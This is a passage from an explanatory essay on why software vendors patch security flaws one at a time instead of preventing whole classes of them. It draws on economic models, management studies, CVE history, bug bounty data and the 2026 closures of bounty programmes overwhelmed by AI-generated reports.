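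Outside inspection is the usual remedy, and Anderson was scathing about it. Vendors that paid for their own Common Criteria evaluation could shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. He also thought a certificate could make a product worth less to its users, because a court might be less willing to order the release of technical documents about it. Managers who buy software have their own reasons not to look closely, since choosing a well-known supplier makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong, even if they know a better product exists.

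A market in vulnerabilities is another possible remedy. If a flaw in one product sells for $1,000 and a flaw in another sells for $100,000, the second product is probably harder to break into, and buyers could compare the two prices. Anderson and Moore also report a proposal by the economist Rainer Böhme for pairs of contracts, one paying out if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date and the other if somebody does. The price of the first would show roughly how likely traders think it is that nobody will find one by then. Two firms were already buying flaws when Anderson and Moore wrote, but they did not publish their prices, so software buyers learned nothing from them.

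The evidence for the lemons argument is thin. Anderson supports it mainly with the complaints of security professionals, and does not compare the prices of secure and insecure products. The argument also applies less to fixes that prevent a whole class of bugs than to careful testing. A buyer can't see how carefully a vendor tested its code, but can ask whether the product is written in a memory-safe language or whether its database library rejects commands glued together with user input. A large customer could insist on checking the answers. Few buyers seem to have asked, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask. Google did advertise Chrome on "speed, simplicity and security", but a vendor can make that claim whether or not it is true.

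### When the vendor runs the software

Many vendors now run their software on their own servers and sell access to it instead of giving customers a program to install. These vendors bear more of the trouble that defects cause, so by the externality argument they should release better products.

Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, modelled this case and found the opposite. The hosting vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the program themselves. It also makes a larger profit, despite its higher defect costs. One plausible reason is that customers who bear fewer of the costs will pay for an imperfect product sooner. Fewer defects may still remain after patching than would be socially efficient, so the extra defects are not necessarily bad for society.

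A higher s may therefore not always mean fewer flaws. This caution applies less to security, because a break-in at a hosting company can also harm people who never chose the product, such as patients whose records a hospital stores there. Hosting does remove the wait for thousands of customers to install a patch, which the model's release date cannot capture, because the vendor updates its own servers. Many of the organisations that ran Apache went six months or more without installing a patch.

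### Competition and the speed of patches

If buyers cannot see how many flaws a product contains, they can at least see how quickly the vendor patches the ones that become public. A group of economists tested whether competition makes vendors faster by looking at flaws that several vendors shared, for example because they had all used the same piece of code. The number of vendors that share a flaw varies from case to case, and so does the number that compete for the same customers. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, estimated two effects:

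- Competition for the same customers brought the patch forward by 52 days on average, because users could compare the vendors' responses and penalise the slow ones.
- The threat of disclosure brought it forward by about 24 days, because the first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw in everyone else's product.

Vendors with 10% higher sales of the product also released patches about two and a half days sooner. This is expected if the cost of a patch is fixed, because a vendor with more customers gets more benefit for the same money. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again found that vendors respond both to rivals and to companies in other markets that share the flaw.

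Their data cover 2000 to 2003. Jo studied only the browser market, using 586 vulnerabilities that researchers reported to vendors between 2007 and 2016. Patches took 100 days on average, and vendors released them about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor. Vendors with a dominant share were slower, though this was clear with only one of Jo's two statistical methods.

Jo models the browser market, where products are free, so vendors compete on quality for users whose attention they can sell to advertisers. In the model, a vendor's spending on security equals the market's total revenue, times the share of users willing to switch, times (n − 1)/2n², where n is the number of equally matched vendors. If the market earns $800 million and every user is willing to switch, two vendors spend $100 million each. Eight vendors spend about $44 million each, because each can win only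 a small part of the market. A monopolist spends nothing, because its users have no alternative. If half the users would never switch, every vendor spends half as much, so in the model a dominant firm with loyal users becomes careless about security.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure competition differently. Arora, Forman and colleagues counted rivals that shared a particular flaw, so customers could compare how vendors handled the same problem. Jo counted the browsers in the market, whether or not they had the flaw. About three quarters of the vulnerabilities Jo studied were in Internet Explorer, so the result may reflect Microsoft's behavior more than the effect of competition.

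The studies disagree, but they all measure a vendor's security by how quickly it releases patches. None counts the flaws that a vendor avoided by changing its language or libraries. If customers judge vendors the same way, competition rewards a vendor for patching quickly but not for having fewer flaws to patch. It could even favour patching bugs one at a time, because a small repair is quicker to release than a new library.

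### What the race leaves unexplained

The race to market does not fully explain why the same classes of flaw kept returning in the products of dominant vendors. Once a vendor dominates its market, a few months' delay no longer threatens it, and it has the money to fix a whole class of flaws. It also has more reason to do so because, as Choi and colleagues point out, large networks attract more attackers.

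Anderson and Moore explain this partly by lock-in. They argue that a platform vendor offers too little security while it is building its position, and afterwards may add more than its customers need, in a form that makes it harder for them to leave. Anderson had reported, for example, that some printer manufacturers had begun to put authentication chips in toner cartridges to protect their own sales. If a customer fitted a competitor's cartridge, the printer quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300. Lock-in explains why a dominant vendor can neglect its customers, but not why vendors such as Microsoft and Google spent heavily on fuzzing and mitigations and still left the coding mistakes possible.

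Volunteer projects are even harder to explain this way. The Apache project had no launch date to meet and no investors to please, and anyone could inspect its code, but its programmers wrote the server in C and patched it one flaw at a time. For most of those years they had no practical memory-safe language to switch to, a limit that had nothing to do with buyers.

SQL injection is possible when a program glues user input into the text of a query. Placeholders prevent this, and a query with placeholders takes about as long to type, so using them from the start would hardly have delayed a release. Changing old queries would have taken longer, but a vendor could have banned glued queries in new code with very little delay. A rush to market therefore cannot be the main reason that so many vendors did not.

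## The view that prevention earns no credit

Banning new code that builds SQL queries by joining user input into the query text would have taken a vendor very little time, but somebody would have had to impose the ban, argue with other teams and take the blame for whatever broke. A programmer who repairs a reported SQL injection flaw closes a ticket with a name and a date on it, and the flaw may get its own number in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Preventing a flaw leaves no such record. According to this view, managers therefore kept moving people from prevention to repair.

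This view concerns money the company itself may lose, whereas the externality argument concerned losses that fall on users. For the vendor in the earlier example that bears 10% of its users' losses, a class-level fix saves about $107 million over ten years and costs $50 million, so the vendor should go ahead. But the manager who proposes the fix has to persuade a finance director that the flaws would have appeared. If the director believes that fewer than 47% of them would have, the savings look smaller than the cost and the company keeps patching. A manager who expects to change jobs after two years has a similar problem, because only about $43 million of the savings arrive by then.

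### Working harder and working smarter

The best-known account of this problem comes from outside software. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, by the MIT management scholars Repenning and Sterman (2001), draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. It examines why so many companies paid for quality programmes that had worked elsewhere and got so little from them. The title came from an engineer at a car company.

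In their model, output depends on the hours people spend working and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Time spent on improvement raises capability after a delay, which is a few months for a simple machine shop and can be several years for complex work such as product development. Capability declines without upkeep.

When output falls short of the target, managers can push people to work longer or have them find and remove the causes of the shortfall. Repenning and Sterman call these the Work Harder loop and the Work Smarter loop. Both are feedback loops because the extra output shrinks the gap that prompted the effort. Working harder closes the gap sooner, but working smarter keeps it closed for longer.

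When people have no spare hours left, they take time from improvement by skipping maintenance, training or documentation. Output rises at once, because capability has not yet had time to fall. Months later each hour produces less, output falls short again, and managers push harder still. The same mechanism can work in a company's favour, since a team with a better process has more time to improve it further.

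A hypothetical team has 100 hours a week, and each working hour produces one unit at first. This capability falls by 5% a month, but each weekly hour spent on improvement adds 0.0025 to it every month, so 20 hours of improvement a week keep it constant.

| Month | Output with 10 hours of improvement | Output with 20 hours | Output with 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| 6 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
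| 12 | 69 | 80 | 86 |
| 24 | 58 | 80 | 95 |

The team that cut improvement time to 10 hours has the highest output for nearly five months, so a manager who compared the three teams after one quarter would copy the wrong one.

Repenning and Sterman think managers seldom notice this trap, because the pressure appears to work. Suppose pressure from above produces six more hours of productive work per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipping improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When output drops a year later, the manager blames the staff again. Companies caught in this trap also promote people who rescue failing projects, and one project leader admitted to rising that way. Once senior, the rescuers tend to favour people like themselves.

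In a software company, patching counts as work, and a fix that prevents a whole class of bugs counts as improvement. A programmer who stays up all weekend to patch a flaw that attackers are using is an obvious candidate for promotion. But the comparison with a factory is inexact, because pumps need regular maintenance, while a library that rejects queries built by joining strings keeps working with little attention. Software vendors should therefore have found prevention more rewarding than factories did.

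### What the company cases found

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared itself with the best firms in its industry and found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. Years of cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, which led to more breakdowns, which took mechanics away from the planned maintenance that remained. A team at the company built a simulation of this and turned it into a game. Players who cut planned maintenance did well for a while, but then their breakdowns and costs rose.

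Direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not assigned at random, so keener managers may account for part of the difference.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team also spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. People on that team had known about the waste and a way to stop it for eight years.

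The butane case resembles SQL injection because the remedy was cheap and the people on the spot already knew it. The cases also weaken the claim that liability alone explains the neglect of prevention. Du Pont and BP paid for their own breakdowns, roughly as a vendor would if it bore 100% of the loss, and they still spent their money on repair. Success did not protect the prevention work at Du Pont. One member of the team expected the company to take people off it as soon as the problems declined, and company-wide cuts later limited the programme's growth.

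Rahmandad, in *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, applied the model to software by studying two products at one large company. The product he calls Alpha had led its market but suffered from long delays and many faults, while Beta nearly always shipped on time and worked well. Alpha's developers, under pressure, found little time for code reviews or detailed plans. Their managers could see the benefit of working fast but could hardly judge the quality of the code while the developers were writing it. Customers later reported the faults, and repairing them took resources away from the next release.

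In Rahmandad's simulation, a development team normally receives requests for six new features a month. The team can recover from a four-month jump to ten, but a jump to thirteen pushes it into permanent firefighting, even after demand returns to six. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, add that well-meaning managers can cause this by overloading the team while searching for the best workload. Two products are a small sample, though, and the several acquisitions and mergers Alpha went through could also explain its decline. The study concerns software faults in general, not security.

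### What the usual numbers reward

Managers give credit for what they count, and the usual security figures count repairs.

| Figure | What improves it | What a class-level fix does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched | Repairing many flaws, including the team's own | Lowers it, because fewer flaws remain to patch |
| Average time to fix | Repairing simple flaws quickly | Can make it worse, because the hard flaws remain |
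| Open critical flaws | Closing tickets, or arguing that a flaw is not critical | Changes nothing at first if the fix covers only new code |

Prevention can greatly increase the average time to fix. Suppose a vendor repairs 40 SQL injection flaws in five days each and ten design flaws in 60 days each. Its average is 16 days. If it eliminates SQL injection, only the design flaws remain and the average rises to 60 days, so the vendor looks almost four times slower after making its product safer. All three figures are still useful, since an unpatched critical flaw endangers users.

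Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, examined 146,000 packages in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. For 85% of the packages, they could not calculate how long the maintainers took to replace flawed components, because either nobody had reported a flaw in the components or a flaw existed and nobody had patched it. A project that chose its components well could therefore have the same blank entry as one that depended on abandoned code.

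Prevention could compete for money more easily if companies knew what insecurity cost them. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers, reported in *Secure By Design* (2024) that companies were not measuring this cost and had no agreed way to do so. Lord and colleagues point out that reports of flaws arrive at random times and pull programmers off other work, so some of the cost may appear only as a delay to another project.

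The committee also doubted an argument often made for early prevention, that repairing a bug at the design stage is 100 times cheaper than repairing it later. People usually attribute this figure to the "IBM Systems Science Institute", but the committee found no evidence that the institute was an official research body. It appears to have been an internal IBM programme that has not existed since the 1980s. The committee called for new studies and added that, if they showed no measurable financial effect, CISA might do better to drop the economic argument. The managers' neglect of prevention is easier to understand given that they had no good figures showing it saved money.

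### Forty flaws repaired and forty prevented

Suppose a vendor's repair team closes 40 reported SQL injection flaws in one year. In the same year, its library team builds a database library like the `run` function described earlier and moves all new code onto it, which prevents about 40 flaws. The repair team's annual report has 40 entries, while the library team's has only one, and a sceptic can say that the flaws would not have appeared even without the library.

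The library team can reply by estimating how many flaws the library has prevented. In 600,000 lines of older code that used the database, testers and outsiders eventually found 120 SQL injection flaws, or 0.2 per thousand lines. This year the vendor's programmers wrote another 200,000 lines, which would have contained 40 flaws at the old rate. Only two have turned up, so the library has prevented about 38, which would have cost $3.8 million to fix at $100,000 a patch. Next year the library will protect another 200,000 lines, while the repair team will have only old flaws left to fix.

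That estimate is too generous because flaws take time to surface. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), a paper on whether the supply of flaws ever runs out, cites a study of the operating system OpenBSD by Ozment and Schechter, who found a median vulnerability lifetime of at least 2.6 years. If only a quarter of SQL injection flaws come to light in the first year, the two flaws found so far imply eight in the end, and the library has prevented 32 flaws instead of 38. The library team should compare its code's flaw count with that of older code at the same age.

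The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. If the vendor's testers spend half as long on the new code, they will find fewer flaws whether or not the library works. The flaw rate might also have changed without the library, for example because the vendor hired better programmers. It is therefore safer to compare the product with a similar one that has not yet adopted the library than with its own past, as Du Pont could do by comparing plants in its programme with the 23 that had not joined.

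Very low counts also make estimates less certain. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates that Android has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. Even if four more turned up, the density would be only one per million, so the small count matters less than it seems. A bigger worry is that most of the Rust is only a few years old.

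The library team could avoid guesswork by checking whether software follows safe practices. CISA's advisers suggested "measuring goodness" in this way as well as measuring badness. For example, a program could count the calls to the old database function in the vendor's code each week as they fell from 1,200 in January to none by December. The count would show only that programmers follow the rule. Somebody would still have to establish, perhaps with the estimate above, that the rule prevents flaws.

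### Paying for fewer flaws

Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tested whether credit changes what programmers do. At the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, 84 students in 14 teams built Android games. Every student could earn up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise the final mark by a full grade. Eight teams earned the bonus by improving the results of automatic security scanners, and six by improving general code quality. The security teams had a median of 0.05 flagged issues per line of code, compared with 0.08 for the others, a statistically significant difference.

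The result is weaker than it looks, because the security teams also wrote more code. The researchers estimated by regression that, by the end of the course, these teams' programs were about 50% longer on the server side and 80% longer on the phone side. A longer program with the same number of issues has fewer issues per line. The security teams were also larger on average, and the researchers note that some of the scanners' findings were unrelated to security.

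The bonus formula rewarded repair over prevention. Each team's bonus depended on how far its issue density had fallen since the previous check. A team that went from 0.10 issues per line to 0.05 would earn five of the ten points available, while a team that stayed at 0.01 would earn none. The students did not know the exact formula, and the researchers had told them that removing every flagged issue would earn the full bonus, so the formula may not have affected their behaviour. If a company paid its staff this way every year, they would have a reason to start with bad code.

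### Where prevention did get money

Nobody sees the accidents that car makers and airlines prevent either, yet both industries have invested heavily in prevention. Car makers, however, neglected it until outsiders intervened. Easterly, in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, compares software today with cars before seat belts. By her account, people had known for decades that cars needed belts, better brakes and stronger frames, but manufacturers changed their designs only after Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and public demand for safer cars.

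They could do so partly because road deaths are hard to hide. The police record them whoever is to blame, and the government estimates how far people drive. Americans suffered about 5.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 and have suffered fewer than 1.5 in recent years. Multiplying the old rate by today's mileage gives the number of deaths expected if driving had become no safer, which is the library team's calculation on a national scale. Better roads and medicine account for part of the fall, but the evidence that driving became safer doesn't depend on car makers' claims. From 1968 the US government also required seat belts in new cars, so engineers no longer had to prove the value of seat belts to a finance director.

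Lord and colleagues describe how aviation experts look beyond the immediate cause of an incident to everything that contributed to it, then recommend changes to training, maintenance or cockpit design. A company whose systems are breached, by contrast, usually investigates in private. The public record of a vulnerability often leaves out the type of mistake behind it, and nobody measures software use the way road safety researchers count miles driven. Until the EU's recent laws, hardly any general rule required vendors to remove a type of flaw.

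Vendors' spending only partly fits this view. Fuzzing fits well because it produces a list of flaws that a team can count and present to its managers. Vendors also widely adopted stack canaries, which fit less well because they remove no flaws and close no tickets. But a canary is mostly a compiler setting that a single engineer can switch on. Banning queries built by joining strings needs the cooperation of every team that writes them, and moving to a new language takes years, so a manager has to defend that work for much longer before there are results to show.

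## The view that the disclosure system rewarded single fixes

Repairing a security flaw often leaves a public record that includes an identifying number, a severity rating, an advisory and sometimes a payment to whoever found the flaw. Security specialists built this system because vendors used to ignore flaws that outsiders reported. Critics complain that every part of the system deals with one flaw at a time, so a vendor that patches flaws singly gets a deadline, some credit and a cheap supply of bug reports, while a vendor that makes the next hundred flaws impossible gets nothing.

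### From a private report to an alert

The path of a single flaw is easiest to follow in curl, a free program and code library, written in C, for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. On 2 September 2026 Stenberg (2026), in *SECURITY ADVISORIES curl 8.22.0*, announced ten flaws along with a new version. One of them, CVE-2026-18924, was in the code for server push, a feature that lets a web server send files the program has not yet requested. In some set-ups curl could keep using a block of memory after releasing it.

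The curl project takes reports privately through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting channels for many vendors. Its security team checks whether the flaw is real, writes a patch, traces the version in which the flaw first appeared and drafts an advisory, and keeps all of this secret until the release. The project can also issue its own CVE numbers, as several hundred other organisations can. In 2026 it refused to assign one to a flaw that needed a series of very unlikely conditions. According to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026), MITRE, which runs the CVE list, asked for the reasons in May and again in June.

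Then somebody has to rate the flaw. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account, into a score from 0 to 10. Stenberg doesn't believe in it, and curl uses four words from "low" to "critical" instead. The two methods can give very different ratings. In June 2026 curl fixed a flaw that could make it send the wrong person's password. If a user asked to log in to a site as Alice, and the password file held only Bob's password for that site, curl could use Bob's. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that all 18 flaws in that release were of medium or low severity. *CVE-2026-8926*, an entry in the security firm Averlon's database, rates the password flaw critical, with a score of 9.1.

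A published patch still has to reach people's machines. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux, had the repaired curl in its testing edition. But weeks after the release, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* still listed its two latest stable editions as vulnerable. Companies usually learn of such flaws from scanners, which compare the installed versions of programs with the CVE list. Stenberg describes meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an old copy of the curl library in a Windows system folder and matched it to several known flaws. The company asked him to update the file, but he couldn't, because another application had put it there and only the people who built that copy could safely replace it.

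No one in this process has to ask why the code could use memory after freeing it. The curl project plans to remove server push, which will also remove any undiscovered flaws in that code, and those flaws won't get CVE entries.

### A common name for each flaw

In the 1990s every security company had its own names for flaws. A directory look-up script called phf, which came with early web servers, let visitors insert commands into it. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles reports of flaws, called the problem CA-96.06, while one company's scanner called it "http-cgi-phf". An administrator with two tools could not easily tell whether they had found two flaws or one. Mann and Christey (1999), two MITRE researchers, proposed a shared list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, and MITRE published the first version that September, with 321 entries. The phf flaw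 became CVE-1999-0067. It was an injection flaw, closely related to SQL injection, but the list only named flaws and did not classify them.

Researchers also disagreed about when to publish. Vendors often ignored private reports, so some researchers posted the details on mailing lists to force a repair, which informed attackers too. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a set time, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. CERT chose 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, chose 90 days in 2014. Microsoft began releasing most of its patches on one day a month in October 2003, so that administrators could plan for them. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* counts 79 repaired flaws in the monthly batch for March 2026 and 966 in the one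 for September.

A vendor can usually write an individual patch in 45 or 90 days, but it can rarely change a language or a widely used library in that time. It may intend to make the larger change later, but the outside pressure ends once the patch is out. Such patches can be very narrow. *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far*, by Project Zero researcher Stone (2022), covers the 18 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited in the first half of 2022 before a patch existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched.

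### Who has to act on a type of mistake

MITRE also runs CWE, a companion list of kinds of mistake that it began in 2006. The flaw in curl's server push belongs to CWE-416, "use after free". The system therefore records a bug's class, but hardly any payments or obligations depend on it.

| Record | What it covers | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | One flaw | The numbering authority, within 72 hours in some critical cases |
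| CVSS score | One flaw | Merchants who take payment cards, if a scan of their systems finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or more |
| CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | One flaw | US civilian agencies, which must repair it by a deadline |
| Bounty | One flaw | The vendor, which owes money to the first valid reporter |
| CWE entry | A type of mistake | Nobody in particular |

A shop can fail its card-security scan for ignoring one flaw with a high severity score, but a vendor whose products have had the same type of flaw, as classified by CWE, every year since 2006 has no deadline for eliminating it. The design duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may eventually create one.

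### What disclosure did for patching

Disclosure made vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws, to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and secret ones. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if a secret flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days, while a public flaw with a 2.5% chance would take an average of 40 days.

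The comparison is observational, and researchers may be quicker to publish the flaws that worry them most, which vendors would have patched quickly anyway. But the result fits the earlier finding that the threat of disclosure alone led vendors to release patches about 24 days sooner.

By speeding up patches, the disclosure system helped users. It also weakened vendors' financial case for eliminating whole classes of recurring flaws, because each flaw was open for less time and did less harm.

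### The first reporter takes the money

Bug bounties added payment. Normally only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, however much work the second one did.

At curl, researchers earned roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. By late 2024 the project had received 477 reports, of which 73 were real vulnerabilities, and researchers had earned $84,260 for 69 of them, according to Stenberg. Harry Sintonen alone had found 25. Larger vendors pay much more. Google's bounties totaled a record $17.1 million in 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports the new top reward for an Android attack.

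Bug bounties look like good value compared with hiring people to look for bugs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments for two browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, which the researchers judged compared well with employing full-time security researchers. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson, 2020) put the average annual cost of a programme below that of hiring two more software engineers.

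Both comparisons set one way of finding bugs against ordinary staff costs, so a vendor can't use them to judge whether the same $190,000 would have done more good paying somebody to build a safer library. Finding bugs also has a different aim from removing their causes. Stenberg says that curl's best bounty hunters check for patterns that have led to flaws before, and reread old fixes for gaps, so they can make money from a recurring mistake. If curl's programmers make the same medium-severity mistake in five places, a hunter can earn up to $12,500, though many vendors pay only once for flaws with a shared cause. Under ordinary bounty rules, a hunter who proposes a function that makes the mistake impossible earns nothing.

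### How a bounty changes the vendor's costs

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a bounty programme as a race. The vendor sets its release date and its prices. Ethical hackers and attackers then search for the flaws that remain, and only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. Each side searches harder when it has more to gain relative to the cost of its effort. Let E be that ratio for an ethical hacker, who can win the bounty and some reputation, and A the ratio for an attacker. If two ethical hackers and two attackers are looking for a flaw that certainly exists, the paper's formula for the chance that an ethical hacker finds it first reduces to

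1/2 + (E − A)/12.

Suppose A is 2, and reputation alone gives the ethical hackers an E of 0.5. They then win 37.5% of the races. If a $50,000 bounty raises E to 3.5, they win 62.5%.

The example can be added to the earlier cost comparison, with 40 flaws a year and $100,000 per patch. In this hypothetical case, a break-in would cost users $5 million and the vendor 7% of that, or $350,000.

| | Vendor's average cost per flaw | Ten-year sum | Against a $50 million class-level fix |
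|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | $318,750 | about $57 million | The class-level fix is cheaper |
| $50,000 bounty | $262,500 | about $47 million | Patching singly is cheaper |

The programme saves the vendor money and cuts its users' losses from $125 million a year to $75 million. But without the programme, this vendor would have built the class-level fix, which would have removed nearly all of those losses. The numbers are invented and close to the point where the vendor's decision would change. A vendor that bore 10% of its users' losses would build the fix with or without the programme.

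In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor can make its product safer before release only by waiting longer, with no option of a class-level fix. They find that a programme, wherever it is workable, raises the vendor's profit and brings the release forward. Much as in the table, the vendor releases earlier because a remaining flaw costs it less, which makes another month of testing less valuable.

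They call this second result conditional and say it holds within the model. It is most plausible where an early launch is very valuable, where bad or duplicate reports do not overwhelm the vendor, and where the vendor can turn good reports into safe patches without a backlog. They also present bounties as a supplement to secure development, and they aim to explain vendors' incentives rather than recommend what would be best for society.

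### Paying for prevention

A bounty can reward more than single fixes. In the October 2013 post *Going beyond vulnerability rewards*, Google (2013) announced payments, initially from $500 to $3,133.70, for improvements to important open-source projects that did more than repair a known bug. One example was cleaning up calls to `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking that the result fits, which is how the overflow described earlier happens. Replacing every such call in a program comes close to a class-level fix, and a rule against new ones would complete it.

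In 2011 Microsoft tried a contest, the BlueHat Prize, which offered more than $250,000 for new defences against attacks on memory errors. The first prize of $200,000 went to Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student at Columbia University, for a tool that checked for a common attack technique. The tool mitigated attacks without fixing the underlying class of bugs.

It is harder to set a reward for prevention than for a bug report. A vendor can test a reported flaw in a few hours, but it may take years to learn whether a change to a library prevented 40 flaws or none. Reviewers also have to judge a large change to code they must then maintain. This may be why schemes that paid for prevention remained small beside ordinary bounties, although Google's 2013 rewards were no lower than what curl later paid for most of its bugs.

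### The bounties close

Bounties were priced on the assumption that reports take skill to write, but AI systems ended that. Stenberg says that more than 15% of curl's reports used to be real vulnerabilities, and that the share fell below 5% in 2025. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, so the time spent per real flaw rose from about ten person-hours to about thirty. Most of the team worked on curl only part-time. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that payments would stop on 31 January, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He blamed AI, but he also complained that many reporters fought hard for their own finding and rarely offered a fix or helped to improve curl in the long run.

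Other bug bounty programmes followed. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne suspended the fund that had paid curl's rewards. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that the software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April, and that submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, more than quadrupled in three weeks of March.

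Google's *OSS VRP*, the page for its open-source bounty programme, listed rewards of $500 to $7,500 for a flaw in one of its flagship projects. In March 2026 Google demanded stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some minor flaws. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, explains that some reporters had sent invented attacks and others real coding mistakes in places no attacker could reach. From 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, but it still accepts reports of attacks on the supply chain, meaning the tools and accounts through which it distributes its code. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions*, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first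 quarter of 2027.

Google suggested that researchers try its other bounties or its Patch Rewards Program, which it had started in 2013. Google had already begun to favour bug reports that included a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. When anyone with an AI system can produce a bug report, vendors have more reason to pay for repairs, and perhaps for prevention. So far Google has changed what it asks for, but there are no figures showing that more money has gone to work on whole classes of bugs.

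curl's experience also casts doubt on how much the bounty itself had shaped the project's habits. Reports fell sharply after the payments stopped. Then, from about March, they rose to more than one a day and were much better than before, Stenberg says, though nobody was paying for them. The AI-found flaws gave the team so much work that it took no reports at all in July. It went on patching them one at a time, and planned to repair 22 in the release due on 14 October. If the bounty had been what kept curl patching singly, its end should have made some difference, though nine months is a short time and the flood of reports left the team little room for anything else.

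### The list under strain

The CVE list has grown with the number of reports. ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* gives more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Its funding has been less secure. The US government pays MITRE to run CVE and CWE, and in April 2025 the contract was within a day of lapsing when it was extended for 11 months, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. CISA said in early 2026 that it would keep funding the programme, but ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the programme's board had not seen the new contract. By June, there was a planned amendment to the annual US defence bill that would write CISA's role into law, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s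 role in cyber vulnerability program*. In August, officials warned Congress against rules too rigid for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

For studying classes of flaw, the labels matter more than the count. Many entries arrive with little detail, and the US National Vulnerability Database has traditionally added the severity score, the affected products and the CWE type. In February 2024 it fell far behind, and thousands of entries piled up without these details. A flaw without a CWE label is missing from any count of its class. CISA now wants to move from what it calls a "growth era" to a "quality era" of more complete records, but its plan sets no deadlines. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the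 figures needed to measure improvement.

### What numbering made visible

Defenders of the system can answer that nobody would know how often the same mistakes recur if MITRE had not numbered the flaws. MITRE compiles its Top 25 from CVE records. Because Microsoft recorded the causes of the flaws to which it gave CVE numbers, its engineer Matt Miller could report in 2019 that memory errors accounted for about 70% of them each year. Google's figures for memory errors in Android come from the same kind of count. These figures give managers much better evidence when they ask for money to fix a whole class of flaws.

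This is a good reply, but the counts came late. Programmers understood memory errors in the 1970s and SQL injection by the end of the 1990s, while CWE dates from 2006 and Miller's figure from 2019. For much of the period, the disclosure system produced the data needed for the argument, but nobody had the job of counting it.

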